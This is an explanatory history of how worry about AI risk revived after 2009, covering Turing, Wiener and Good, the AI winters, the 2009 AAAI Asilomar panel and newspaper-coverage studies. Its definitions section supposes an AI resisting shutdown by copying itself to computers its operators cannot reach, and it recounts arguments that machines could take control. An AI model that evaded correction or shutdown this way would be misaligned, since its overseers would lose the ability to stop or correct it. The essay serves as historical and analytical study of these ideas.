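# How concern about artificial intelligence returned after 2009, and who came to be taken seriously

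## AI and its doubters before 2009

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence in people. John McCarthy coined the name in a proposal dated 31 August 1955 for a workshop at Dartmouth College, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in an essay on the field's history. Worry about where such work might lead is slightly older than the name. A few eminent mathematicians voiced it in the 1950s and 1960s, but for some forty years afterwards most AI researchers left it to novelists and film-makers. After 2009 the worry returned and spread through newspapers and laboratories into politics. As it spread, some people whom the field had avoided gained a hearing, and some confident doubters, though by no means all, came to look foolish.

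*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means a machine that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do. A single such system could draft a lease, teach a child fractions and find the fault in a program it had never seen. According to TIME, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the phrase in 1997, and Shane Legg, a computer scientist who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2002. People still disagree about what counts as AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's current scale, on which "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while "full AGI" could also produce new scientific theories or symphonies.

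A *superintelligence* would be far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its advantage over a leading chemist would be roughly like the chemist's over a schoolchild. An *intelligence explosion* is the conjectured process in which machines design better machines, which then design still better ones, at increasing speed. One machine might need a year to design its successor, the successor a month, and the one after that a day. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built, as when operators press the off switch but the program has already copied itself to computers they cannot reach. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone poses such a risk, but a recession does not. People could lose control of a machine that is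 not superintelligent, and losing control of a single power grid would be a disaster but not an existential one.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

The mathematician Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, told listeners that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He gave little argument for this, but pointed to the same idea in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*.

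In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them and therefore always remain open to correction. Wiener was a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He used the draughts-playing programs of the day as his example. The simplest kind gives fixed weights to features of the board, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games, works out which weights would have matched the wins better than the losses, and uses the new weights in later games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could beat the people who had written them, using tactics those people had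 not foreseen.

Wiener feared such machines for two reasons. They act faster than people can follow, so people may not understand what is happening until long after the damage is done. They also pursue the goal in their instructions, even if their owner had something else in mind. The owner of a bottle factory who sets it to maximise production may go bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. A computer that learns strategy from war games with badly chosen rules may win on points but destroy the country. Wiener wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". A machine could do this kind of harm without being cleverer than its makers, if it was fast and its goal was slightly wrong.

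The idea of runaway improvement came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

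Good's first step, that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, is true by definition. His claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is weaker, because a machine may out-design every human engineer and still find each improvement harder than the last, in which case progress would slow down. The closest Good came to evidence was a guess that if anyone could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, doubling the spending would probably produce an ultraintelligent one.

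Good was hopeful at the time, and began the paper by saying human survival depended on building such a machine early, but he later lost that hope. The film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, describes a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998 for an award ceremony, where nobody read it aloud. In it Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines. Barrat also notes that later writers nearly always leave out the proviso about control when they quote the line about the last invention.

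Distinguished researchers had published the main elements of the modern worry by 1965, one of them in the journal *Science*, but their work started no line of research. Good found it "curious" that his point was so seldom made outside science fiction. The association with fiction probably didn't help the idea, and Turing and Wiener had added to it by referring to the novelist Samuel Butler.

### The AI winters

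AI researchers did worry about funding. Periods when funding and interest fell after AI failed to meet expectations are called AI winters, and there are usually said to have been two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to about 2000.

Early AI researchers set high expectations for the field themselves. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in the late 1950s that by 1967 a computer would become world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Neither happened on time. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and funding ended after about $20 million of spending. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British authorities that AI had failed in its "grandiose objectives". His main objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches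 through possibilities does well on a toy problem, but on a real one the possibilities multiply so fast that the search never finishes. British AI research shrank to a few universities. The next year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year at Carnegie Mellon University. It had hoped for a system that could take a pilot's spoken commands, but the one it received understood English only when the words came in a particular order. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, blamed exaggeration by researchers, who he said did not dare to promise less in a new proposal than in the last one.

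Funding returned to AI in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply long lists of if-then rules drawn from human specialists. One of them, XCON, saved the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million over six years. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society in the United States, a panel warned that enthusiasm was out of control. The phrase "AI winter", modelled on "nuclear winter", dates from that discussion. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran much of this software collapsed. Expert systems were also hard to update, could not learn, and made absurd mistakes on unusual inputs.

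The historian Thomas Haigh disputes this picture, at least for the 1970s. Membership of the main special-interest group for AI in the United States rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, years when the AI winter should have been at its worst. Haigh's figures suggest that the cuts fell on a few large laboratories while the field kept growing. But the field's reputation seems to have suffered, judging by what researchers called their work. By the 2000s, many people doing what an outsider would call AI described it as machine learning, informatics, knowledge-based systems or computational intelligence. Some thought their subject really was a different one. Others wanted a name that wasn't associated with broken promises, because it made funding easier to get. John Markoff of *The New York Times* reported in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence"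 for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers.

People in that position had little reason to talk about machines taking over the world. Vassilis Galanos argues in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* that communities working on symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and symbols, were wary after the AI winters and so often criticised claims of existential risk. The link is plausible, since predictions of superintelligence sound much like the promises that had ruined the field's credibility. It is harder to say how much of the silence this explains, because most researchers may have thought the machines too weak to fear.

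### Dreyfus and the engineers

Anyone who said the field was failing also had a hard time. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then at MIT, spent a summer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and wrote a paper called *Alchemy and AI*. *Alchemy and AI* argued that early successes in AI were no more a first step to intelligence than the alchemists' successes were a first step to gold.

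Dreyfus held that the programme rested on four assumptions its practitioners took as axioms: that the brain works by something like on-off switches, that the mind follows formal rules, that all knowledge can be put into formal terms, and that the world consists of independent facts. He denied each of them. His most durable point was that people follow rules against a background of habits, bodily skills and a sense of what matters in the situation, and that they have never written this background down. People recognise faces, for example, without following a list of instructions. A programmer who tries to supply the background as further rules will need more background to apply those rules.

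The response to Dreyfus's paper was personal. Simon complained about "the RAND name attached to that garbage". Seymour Papert, a leading AI researcher at MIT, dismissed a third of the paper as gossip. He also arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against a program and was pleased when the program won. Dreyfus remembered that colleagues in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early conversation program ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus on the substance but deliberately ate with him in public because he thought the treatment childish.

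Then the predictions failed and the expert systems turned out brittle in much the way Dreyfus had described. In 1993 Daniel Crevier, a historian of the field, wrote that time had proved some of Dreyfus's comments perceptive. "I figure I won and it's over," Dreyfus said in 2007, "they've given up." That was a fair verdict on symbolic AI but less fair on machine intelligence in general. The field had by then moved towards statistical methods that learn from examples, and neural networks, the most thorough version of that idea, were only temporarily out of favour. The argument that nobody can write down everything people know has much less force against such methods, because they don't need anyone to write it all down.

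### Who counted around 2005

By the mid-2000s, AI researchers earned respect by building systems that worked on limited problems. Speech recognition had become a business worth billions of dollars. In October 2005, a Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun won DARPA's race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. People who talked about machines surpassing human intelligence mostly spoke to audiences outside the field.

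The best known was Ray Kurzweil, a successful inventor whose books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) forecast human-level machines within a few decades and mostly welcomed them. Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was alarmed by Kurzweil's writing and argued in *Wired* magazine in 2000 that humanity should give up some lines of research in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology. Both men had reputations as technologists, but neither spoke as an AI researcher.

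Eliezer Yudkowsky had no such reputation. He was self-taught and had no degree. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute, a small charity that lived on private donations and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues give the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and trace that idea back to Good, the writer Vernor Vinge and Kurzweil. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had set out the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper, had a more conventional career. In 2005 he became director of the new Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, an academic post, though in philosophy. Both men's readers were mostly philosophers, futurists and people on internet mailing lists.

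Legg's account is useful because he worked in the field. On his company's podcast, *DeepMind* (2022), he recalled that ten to twelve years earlier the notion of AGI had been "lunatic fringe", and that people in the field would roll their eyes and walk away. He also told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading neural-network researchers, had thought him "pretty crazy" for his forecast of human-level machines. Legg was speaking after his bet had paid off, and people in that position tend to remember the mockery. His dates also point to about 2010 to 2012, not 2005, although the earlier years were probably no kinder. Still, working on a disreputable subject did not end his career. He wrote a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*, won a prize for it, and went on to a research post at University College London. Those who wanted to work on AGI openly started their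 own annual conference in 2008.

### Two meanings of "sceptic"

Legg's colleagues walked away at the idea that AGI might be built soon, which is a separate question from whether it would be dangerous. The word "sceptic" causes confusion because it covers doubt on either question. A *capability sceptic* doubts that AI, or its current methods, will soon reach human-level ability, while a *risk sceptic* doubts that advanced AI would threaten humanity, however capable it is. Dreyfus was a capability sceptic, and the strength of his critique of symbolic AI does not depend on whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

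A person can doubt that machines will match human intelligence without doubting that they could be dangerous, and vice versa. Wiener expected the brain to remain better than any machine at some level of thought for a long time, but he still feared disaster. Kurzweil expected machines to overtake people and was broadly cheerful about it, though he conceded in print that the technology carried dangers. Legg has neither doubt, since he expects AGI and has led DeepMind's work on keeping it safe. Brooks has both, since he thinks that "we have hardly even gotten started" on AI and has dismissed fears of malevolent machines as a mistake for centuries to come.

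If machines learn to do something a capability sceptic said they could not, that sceptic was wrong. This does little to weaken a risk sceptic's position, unless his only reason for not worrying was that machines would never be able to do it.

### Being taken seriously

Being right does not guarantee a hearing either. *Standing* means being treated as worth answering. The signs of it are that experts reply to a person's arguments, conference organisers invite them, funders pay for their work, journalists report their views as more than a curiosity, and officials use those views in policy. A crank here means someone whom experts mock or ignore and whom institutions leave out.

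The signs of standing sometimes conflict. Dreyfus was ridiculed in the 1960s, yet RAND published his work, and Simon and Papert replied to it. Yudkowsky had money and devoted readers before 2009 but few replies from AI researchers. Press coverage alone is weak evidence of standing, since newspapers also reported Simon's predictions, which failed. Simon nonetheless kept every sign of standing, including a Nobel Prize in economics.

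Sociologists call arguments over who counts as a proper expert *boundary work*. Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, treated the line between science and its imitations as a practical problem for scientists, who draw it to win authority and careers, to deny both to "pseudoscientists", and to keep politicians out of their research. Both sides in the quarrel over *Alchemy and AI* were doing boundary work. Dreyfus likened AI to alchemy, a famous pseudoscience, and Simon objected less that Dreyfus was mistaken than that he had used RAND's reputation to gain credibility.

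The later dispute over AI risk follows the same pattern. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, studied celebrated scientists and entrepreneurs who warned about AI after 2014, and called their knowledge of the subject "questionable". Roman Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist who takes the danger seriously, questioned the doubters instead in *AI Risk Skepticism*. The paper compared doubt about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism, listed "AI Risk Denialism" among its keywords, and proposed ways to reduce such doubt among AI researchers.

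## 2009: the Asilomar panel and the rise in press coverage

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. He was president of the field's professional society, the AAAI, by then renamed the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. According to the charge AAAI published, the panel was to respond to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines and to consider whether machines might reach or surpass human abilities. Most of the society's members had not taken up these questions. The charge cited Good's argument about the intelligence explosion, published more than forty years earlier, and Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when machines overtake people and change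 becomes too fast to follow.

The panel had twenty-five members, counting the chairs. They included Sebastian Thrun, whose team had won the desert race in 2005; Andrew Ng, a machine-learning specialist at Stanford; and Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of cognitive science. The society was taking AI's long-term future seriously, but it did not give the same regard to the people who had been raising the subject, and Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Kurzweil were not on the panel. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that it also had nobody from machine ethics, the small field that studies how to make machines behave morally.

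Panel members worked in three groups. David McAllester, who ran the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the group on the pace of AI, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired the group on disruptive advances and their timing, and David Waltz of Columbia University chaired the group on ethics and law. By the time Horvitz and Selman wrote up the results, the subject of Tambe's group had become "shorter-term challenges".

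After several months of email and telephone calls, the panel met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, or splicing genes from one organism into another. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) admitted that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous place to meet, but also because of the 1975 meeting. They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and hoped to write something as crisp and readable as the 1975 report.

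They thought the two situations were otherwise different. The biologists had only recently learned to alter genetic material, events were moving fast, and everyone remembered the recent moratorium on the research. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI scientists called the pace somewhat disappointing. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from some years later, Selman added a practical difference. The DNA experiments put laboratory staff and the public at immediate risk, and physical containment did much to reduce that risk. A technique such as face recognition, which already exists and has many uses, is much harder to restrict.

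### What the panel concluded

Horvitz and Selman published an interim report in August 2009. Its tone was generally enthusiastic about what AI would do for medicine, transport, education and science. They recorded "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", and about a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. McAllester's group thought that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary problems of putting AI to use. It suggested that researchers tell people outside the field that the radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention to nearer-term problems that someone could act on.

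Two of the group's other ideas were less reassuring. Members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable, to minimise surprises. Verifying a system means establishing in advance that it will stay within stated limits, for instance that the program running a lift will never open the doors between floors. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of the forms it might take, so that technical work could show how likely and how dangerous each one was. An *early warner*, meaning someone who argued publicly before 2014 that advanced AI could escape human control, could have supported both proposals.

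The group on shorter-term challenges wanted AI that protects privacy, explains its reasoning and hands control back to people smoothly. It also worried about criminals and hostile governments, and about a future computer virus that might study its victims for a long time and then secretly do something damaging. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case, but they recommended defensive research "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Waltz's group asked who is liable when an autonomous system makes an expensive mistake. It had in mind systems that might one day make decisions, or advise people, about medical treatment or the targeting of weapons. The group also asked what happens to people who deal with machines that seem to care about them but feel nothing.

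The people who warned early about loss of control wanted preparation to begin before there was evidence of harm. The panel firmly recommended this for crime but only in general terms for loss of control, probably because its members could easily picture clever malware but not a superintelligence.

The report is weakest in the reasoning behind its main finding. Horvitz and Selman proposed sharing the rationale for scientists' comfort with the public, but they did not explain it, and they gave no probabilities or dates. The closest they came was the remark about disappointing progress. That remark reflects scepticism about AI's capabilities, and it bears more on when machines might become dangerous than on whether they would.

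The panel's final report had still not appeared in 2012, when the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the interim one as Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012), and AAAI's page on the panel still offers only the chairs' report and some slides. The collection printed two replies with the report. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, attributed the panel's caution to the field's disappointments. He thought a breakthrough might come fairly soon from work inspired by the brain, such as deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data. Simply dismissing human-level machines, he wrote, might turn out to be "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge's reply was milder. He agreed with the chairs that better collaboration would be valuable, and thought nobody needed to be a lone voice on the singularity,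 since more and more people would join the effort, "mostly for happy reasons".

### The story in The New York Times

The public learned of the panel from the press before it could read the report. The New York Times published John Markoff's *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) online on 25 July 2009 and on the front page the next day. Markoff began with scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. Later in the article, he reported that the same scientists "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences" and thought they were a long way from building Hal, the computer that takes over the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They were more concerned about criminals using software that could pass for a human voice, about jobs, and about robots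 that kill without a human decision, which they believed already existed or soon would.

The scientists did worry, as the headline said, but mostly about other things. Tom Mitchell, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Markoff that he had arrived very optimistic, thinking Bill Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and that the meeting had changed his thinking. He now wanted to speak out about the vast amount of data on people's personal lives.

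Horvitz compared the excitement about intelligent machines to the Rapture, the moment when some Christians expect God to carry believers up to heaven. But he also insisted that computer scientists had to respond to the idea of superintelligent machines, because of "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people who were very concerned. Markoff said in a comment under *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), a post by a blogger who signed as JGF, that Horvitz had told him about Good's intelligence explosion. Horvitz, who had convened the largely sceptical panel, therefore helped bring the idea to front-page readers. JGF had expected little of the conference, but after reading AAAI's official charge was impressed that the society was taking the subject seriously.

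Others were not. A reader of the technology site Slashdot (2009) wrote that anyone in the profession who feared a machine takeover had lost the right to be called a computer scientist. One pseudonymous comment is weak evidence of what the profession thought, but it is a very clear example of boundary work.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow knew several of the panellists and thought the newspaper story read a bit like bad science fiction. But his blog post *The Singularity* (2009) recounts a conversation with McAllester, who would not give a date for the singularity but said it could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. McAllester expected two milestones. The first was easy conversation between people and computers, which people would notice when automated help systems became helpful. The second was an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer improves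 itself, the improved version does the same, and so on. Machines would be able to do everything people can only after this second milestone.

The chain reaction is Good's intelligence explosion under another name. McAllester, who chaired the group on concerns and control, therefore thought it inevitable, while the panel as a whole doubted it would happen. The report accurately described the panel as sceptical "overall", but readers could not have guessed how strongly one of its senior members disagreed. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, a conference programme, lists six speakers for the public briefing on 15 July. They include the other two group chairs but not McAllester, though nothing suggests that anyone kept him away.

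Fortnow disagreed with McAllester completely. He believed that people have a self-awareness and a kind of reasoning that no machine can achieve, and that "we'll never see a Singularity". He gave no argument for this, and his readers pressed him for one. One likened him to the nineteenth-century chemists who believed that nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory. McAllester's first milestone, easy conversation with computers, arrived in the early 2020s.

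Some of the people most likely to dispute the panel's interim report, the field's most authoritative answer yet to the fear of an intelligence explosion, did not read it for months. A participant in an online forum where many of the early warners gathered found the report only in 2010, through a discussion on another site, and wondered how everyone on the forum had missed it. The participant had also looked for the panel's justification and found none.

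In early 2014 Horvitz proposed a much longer programme to Stanford University. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced it back to the panel. The programme's agenda ranged from economics to warfare and included loss of control of AI. Horvitz thought that delays in putting useful AI to work would probably continue to outweigh such concerns, but that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. He said that by about 2014 a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear.

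### Thirty years of newspaper articles

Horvitz later worked with Ethan Fast of Stanford to measure how one newspaper had written about AI over three decades. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) is the main source for the claim that concern about AI rose sharply after 2009.

They collected everything The New York Times published from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, more than 3 million articles. They split the articles into paragraphs, because a single sentence often leaves out what "it" refers to and a whole article is too long for a reader to label reliably. They kept only the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000 out of tens of millions.

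Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then read each paragraph independently. They rated on five-point scales how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked yes or no for specific hopes and concerns, such as better healthcare, lost jobs, or people losing control of powerful AI systems. The workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph related to AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

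Fast and Horvitz turned these labels into yearly figures of two kinds, which are easy to confuse:

- For the volume of coverage, they counted the articles with relevant paragraphs and divided by all the articles the newspaper published that year.
- For a particular concern, they counted the articles with at least one paragraph expressing it and divided by that year's articles about AI.

The second figure can therefore rise even in a year when the newspaper hardly mentions AI.

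They also had to decide how many of the three workers must tick a concern before it counted. They tested each possible rule on one concern, military uses of AI, by checking every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked for it. *Precision* is the proportion of paragraphs accepted by a rule that express the concern, and *recall* is the proportion of paragraphs expressing the concern that the rule accepts.

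| Votes required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Requiring two votes eliminated false alarms but missed two in five of the real cases. Because many concerns were rare to begin with, Fast and Horvitz required only one vote and accepted that about a fifth of the labels would be wrong. The perfect recall in the first row doesn't account for paragraphs that all three workers overlooked, because Fast and Horvitz checked only paragraphs that at least one worker had ticked. They acknowledged this and called the figure a proxy.

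Coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995, and then rose dramatically from late 2009. HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a popular summary of the study, puts the share of articles discussing AI in 2016 at more than four times the 2009 share. Throughout the thirty years, there were roughly two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones, but the share of AI articles mentioning loss of control grew to more than triple its 1980s level. Fears for jobs and hopes for healthcare also rose sharply. The complaint that AI was making too little progress had peaked in 1988, and recent articles that mentioned it often referred to those earlier failures.

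Fear could triple while the balance of tone hardly changed. A hypothetical newspaper that publishes 100,000 articles a year can show how.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI | 100 | 400 |
| Optimistic | 50 | 200 |
| Pessimistic | 20 | 80 |
| Mentioning loss of control | 4 | 48 |

Optimistic articles outnumber pessimistic ones by 2.5 to 1 in both years. But the share of AI articles that mention loss of control triples, from 4% to 12%, and because there are four times as many AI articles in the later year, the number that mention it grows twelvefold. A regular reader would have good reason to feel that the newspaper had become more frightening. The overall tone can stay the same because other complaints have faded, or because a cheerful article about driverless cars may spend one paragraph on loss of control. Even in the later year, only about one in two thousand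 of all the newspaper's articles mentions the fear.

### How firm is the date?

Fast and Horvitz called the cause of the rise unclear. They observed that it followed a revival of neural networks and the front-page story about Asilomar, but did not claim that either caused it. Even the order is slightly uncertain, since they describe counting articles by calendar year, and a yearly count cannot separate the months before July 2009 from the months after. The panel was also partly a response to existing attention. Horvitz and Selman wrote that some members felt a sense of urgency among non-experts, and mentioned Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name. If interest was already growing, it may have led to both the panel and the press coverage.

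The figures for loss of control are based on only 231 mentions that the workers marked in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so the level for the 1980s must depend on a small number of articles. If these labels were wrong as often as those for military uses, about 44 of the 231 would be mistakes. A steady error rate would not create an upward trend by itself, but it makes "more than triple" a rough figure.

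Another reason for care is that the panel and the best-known study measuring what followed it are not independent evidence. Horvitz convened the panel, spoke to the reporter, and then co-wrote the study, which names the resulting story as a possible influence. The study's list of hopes and concerns drew on the panel's work, and its 2009 example of loss-of-control coverage is the opening of Markoff's article. This does not make the counts wrong, since hired workers did the labelling.

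Fast and Horvitz also looked for confirmation outside the newspaper. They trained a simple statistical classifier on their labelled paragraphs to learn which words tend to accompany fear of losing control, then ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". The classifier had a precision of 0.8 on 100 posts they checked by hand. The share of posts about loss of control changed in much the same way as in the newspaper, which is decent evidence that the growth of the fear in those years was not peculiar to one newspaper. The Reddit data cannot confirm the 2009 date because they begin later, and they do not measure the volume of coverage.

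Researchers who used other newspapers mostly put the big increase later. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, found about 2,500 articles with the phrase "artificial intelligence" in five American dailies between January 2009 and September 2018. They read 399 of them, drawn in proportion to each year's output, so the sample reflects how coverage changed over time. Their percentages imply that the sample included 4 articles from 2009, 10 from 2014, 24 from 2015, 67 from 2016 and 142 from the first eight and a half months of 2018. Coverage grew from almost nothing in 2009, but the steep increase came after 2014. Because the study begins in 2009, it cannot show whether that year was a turning point, and more than half of the articles again came from The New York Times.

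Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia*, studied coverage in The New York Times and The Washington Post since 1985. They found that articles connecting AI and automation with work, art and education increased strongly from 2013, and that hype peaked in 2016 and 2017. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, wrote that AI became ubiquitous in the news in the mid-2010s. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, reviewed this literature and dated the increase to about 2014 to 2016.

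The two dates for the rise are compatible. AI's share of New York Times coverage seems to have started rising around 2009, after a long slump, and most readers would have noticed the change some five years later. The Asilomar story coincides with the start of the rise, but no one has shown that it was the cause, and one front-page article is minor compared with everything else that happened in AI over the following decade.

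The finding about tone has held up better. Cools and colleagues read 1,039 articles by hand and also found more optimism than pessimism, although their sample covered automation as well as AI. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites Garvey and Maskal, who found mostly positive reporting from 1956 to 2018 in outlets including the Associated Press and Reuters. Nguyen and Hekman, however, found that the tone grew more critical over time. Chuan and colleagues may have found part of the reason. Before 2015, the few articles in their sample were mostly positive or mixed, and negative ones multiplied as the total grew. They also noticed that newspapers described job losses and misuse in some detail but stayed vague about threats to human existence.

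### Coverage after 2016

Later researchers have used other outlets and other measures, so nobody can simply extend Fast and Horvitz's curves to the present. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, still describe large-scale study of how people talk about AI as a relatively small field. But the volume of coverage has clearly grown. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) covers 22,230 articles from ten technology outlets and shows jumps in 2016 and again in November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. However, it uses each outlet's own AI section, so the early numbers partly reflect when editors began using that label.

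Ryazanov and colleagues studied the second jump by collecting 5,846 articles published within six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites rather than the usual prestigious newspapers. The average rose from 132 articles a month before the launch to 842 after it. The researchers used software to sort the sentences that mention AI by the kind of situation they describe, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related passage rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

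The researchers also read 400 of the danger-related sentences themselves, half from before the launch and half from after. In the earlier half, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences, and the rest were neutral or described AI protecting people from something else. In the later half, AI was the source of the danger in about two thirds. Much of the new worry concerned fraud and cheating, which chatbots had made easier. Broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from around 15% of these sentences to nearly 30%. That category would include vague talk of AI as a menace to humanity, but it is broader than loss of control. The two studies' figures are not comparable.

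Heavy press coverage continued. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC 2025) counted 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI, which produces text and images, in European online media between January 2022 and July 2025. Fast and Horvitz had found about 8,000 paragraphs on AI in thirty years of one newspaper.

Findings on tone depend heavily on what researchers count and where they count it. Coverage in the technology outlets became both more positive and more negative after 2022, and less of it was neutral. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* compared 7,840 articles and found liberal-leaning American outlets more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones, mainly because they worried more about AI magnifying social bias. This complicates research on press coverage, which relies heavily on The New York Times. Headlines remain more positive than the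 danger counts would suggest. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* classified 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and rated 18.3% positive, 5.1% negative and most neutral.

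## 2009 to 2014: deep learning and the return of neural-network researchers

The Asilomar panel took some comfort from AI's slow and steady progress. Progress became much faster soon after the panel met, mostly because of neural networks, a technique that mainstream AI researchers had twice given up on. Between 2009 and 2012, a small group of researchers used neural networks to beat the best existing programs at recognising speech and then objects in photographs.

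### How a layered network learns

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells and arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by a *weight*, and adds up the results. In a common design, the unit passes on the total if that is positive, and zero otherwise.

Suppose a unit receives the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, with a weight of +1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. If the brightnesses are 0.9 and 0.2, the unit passes on 0.7. If both are 0.9, it passes on 0. It responds only where a bright area has a darker one to its right, so it is a crude edge detector. A unit in the next layer can combine several edge detectors into a corner detector, and units in higher layers can respond to wheels or faces.

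Computer-vision researchers used to design such detectors, called *features*, by hand. A deep network learns its own from labelled examples:

1. The weights start as small random numbers, and the program calculates a score for every possible label of a picture. At first the scores are meaningless.
2. The program compares the scores with the correct label and calculates a single number, the error.
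3. Working backwards from the last layer to the first, it calculates how much the error would rise or fall if each weight were slightly larger. This step is called *back-propagation*.
4. It changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with more pictures, often millions of times.

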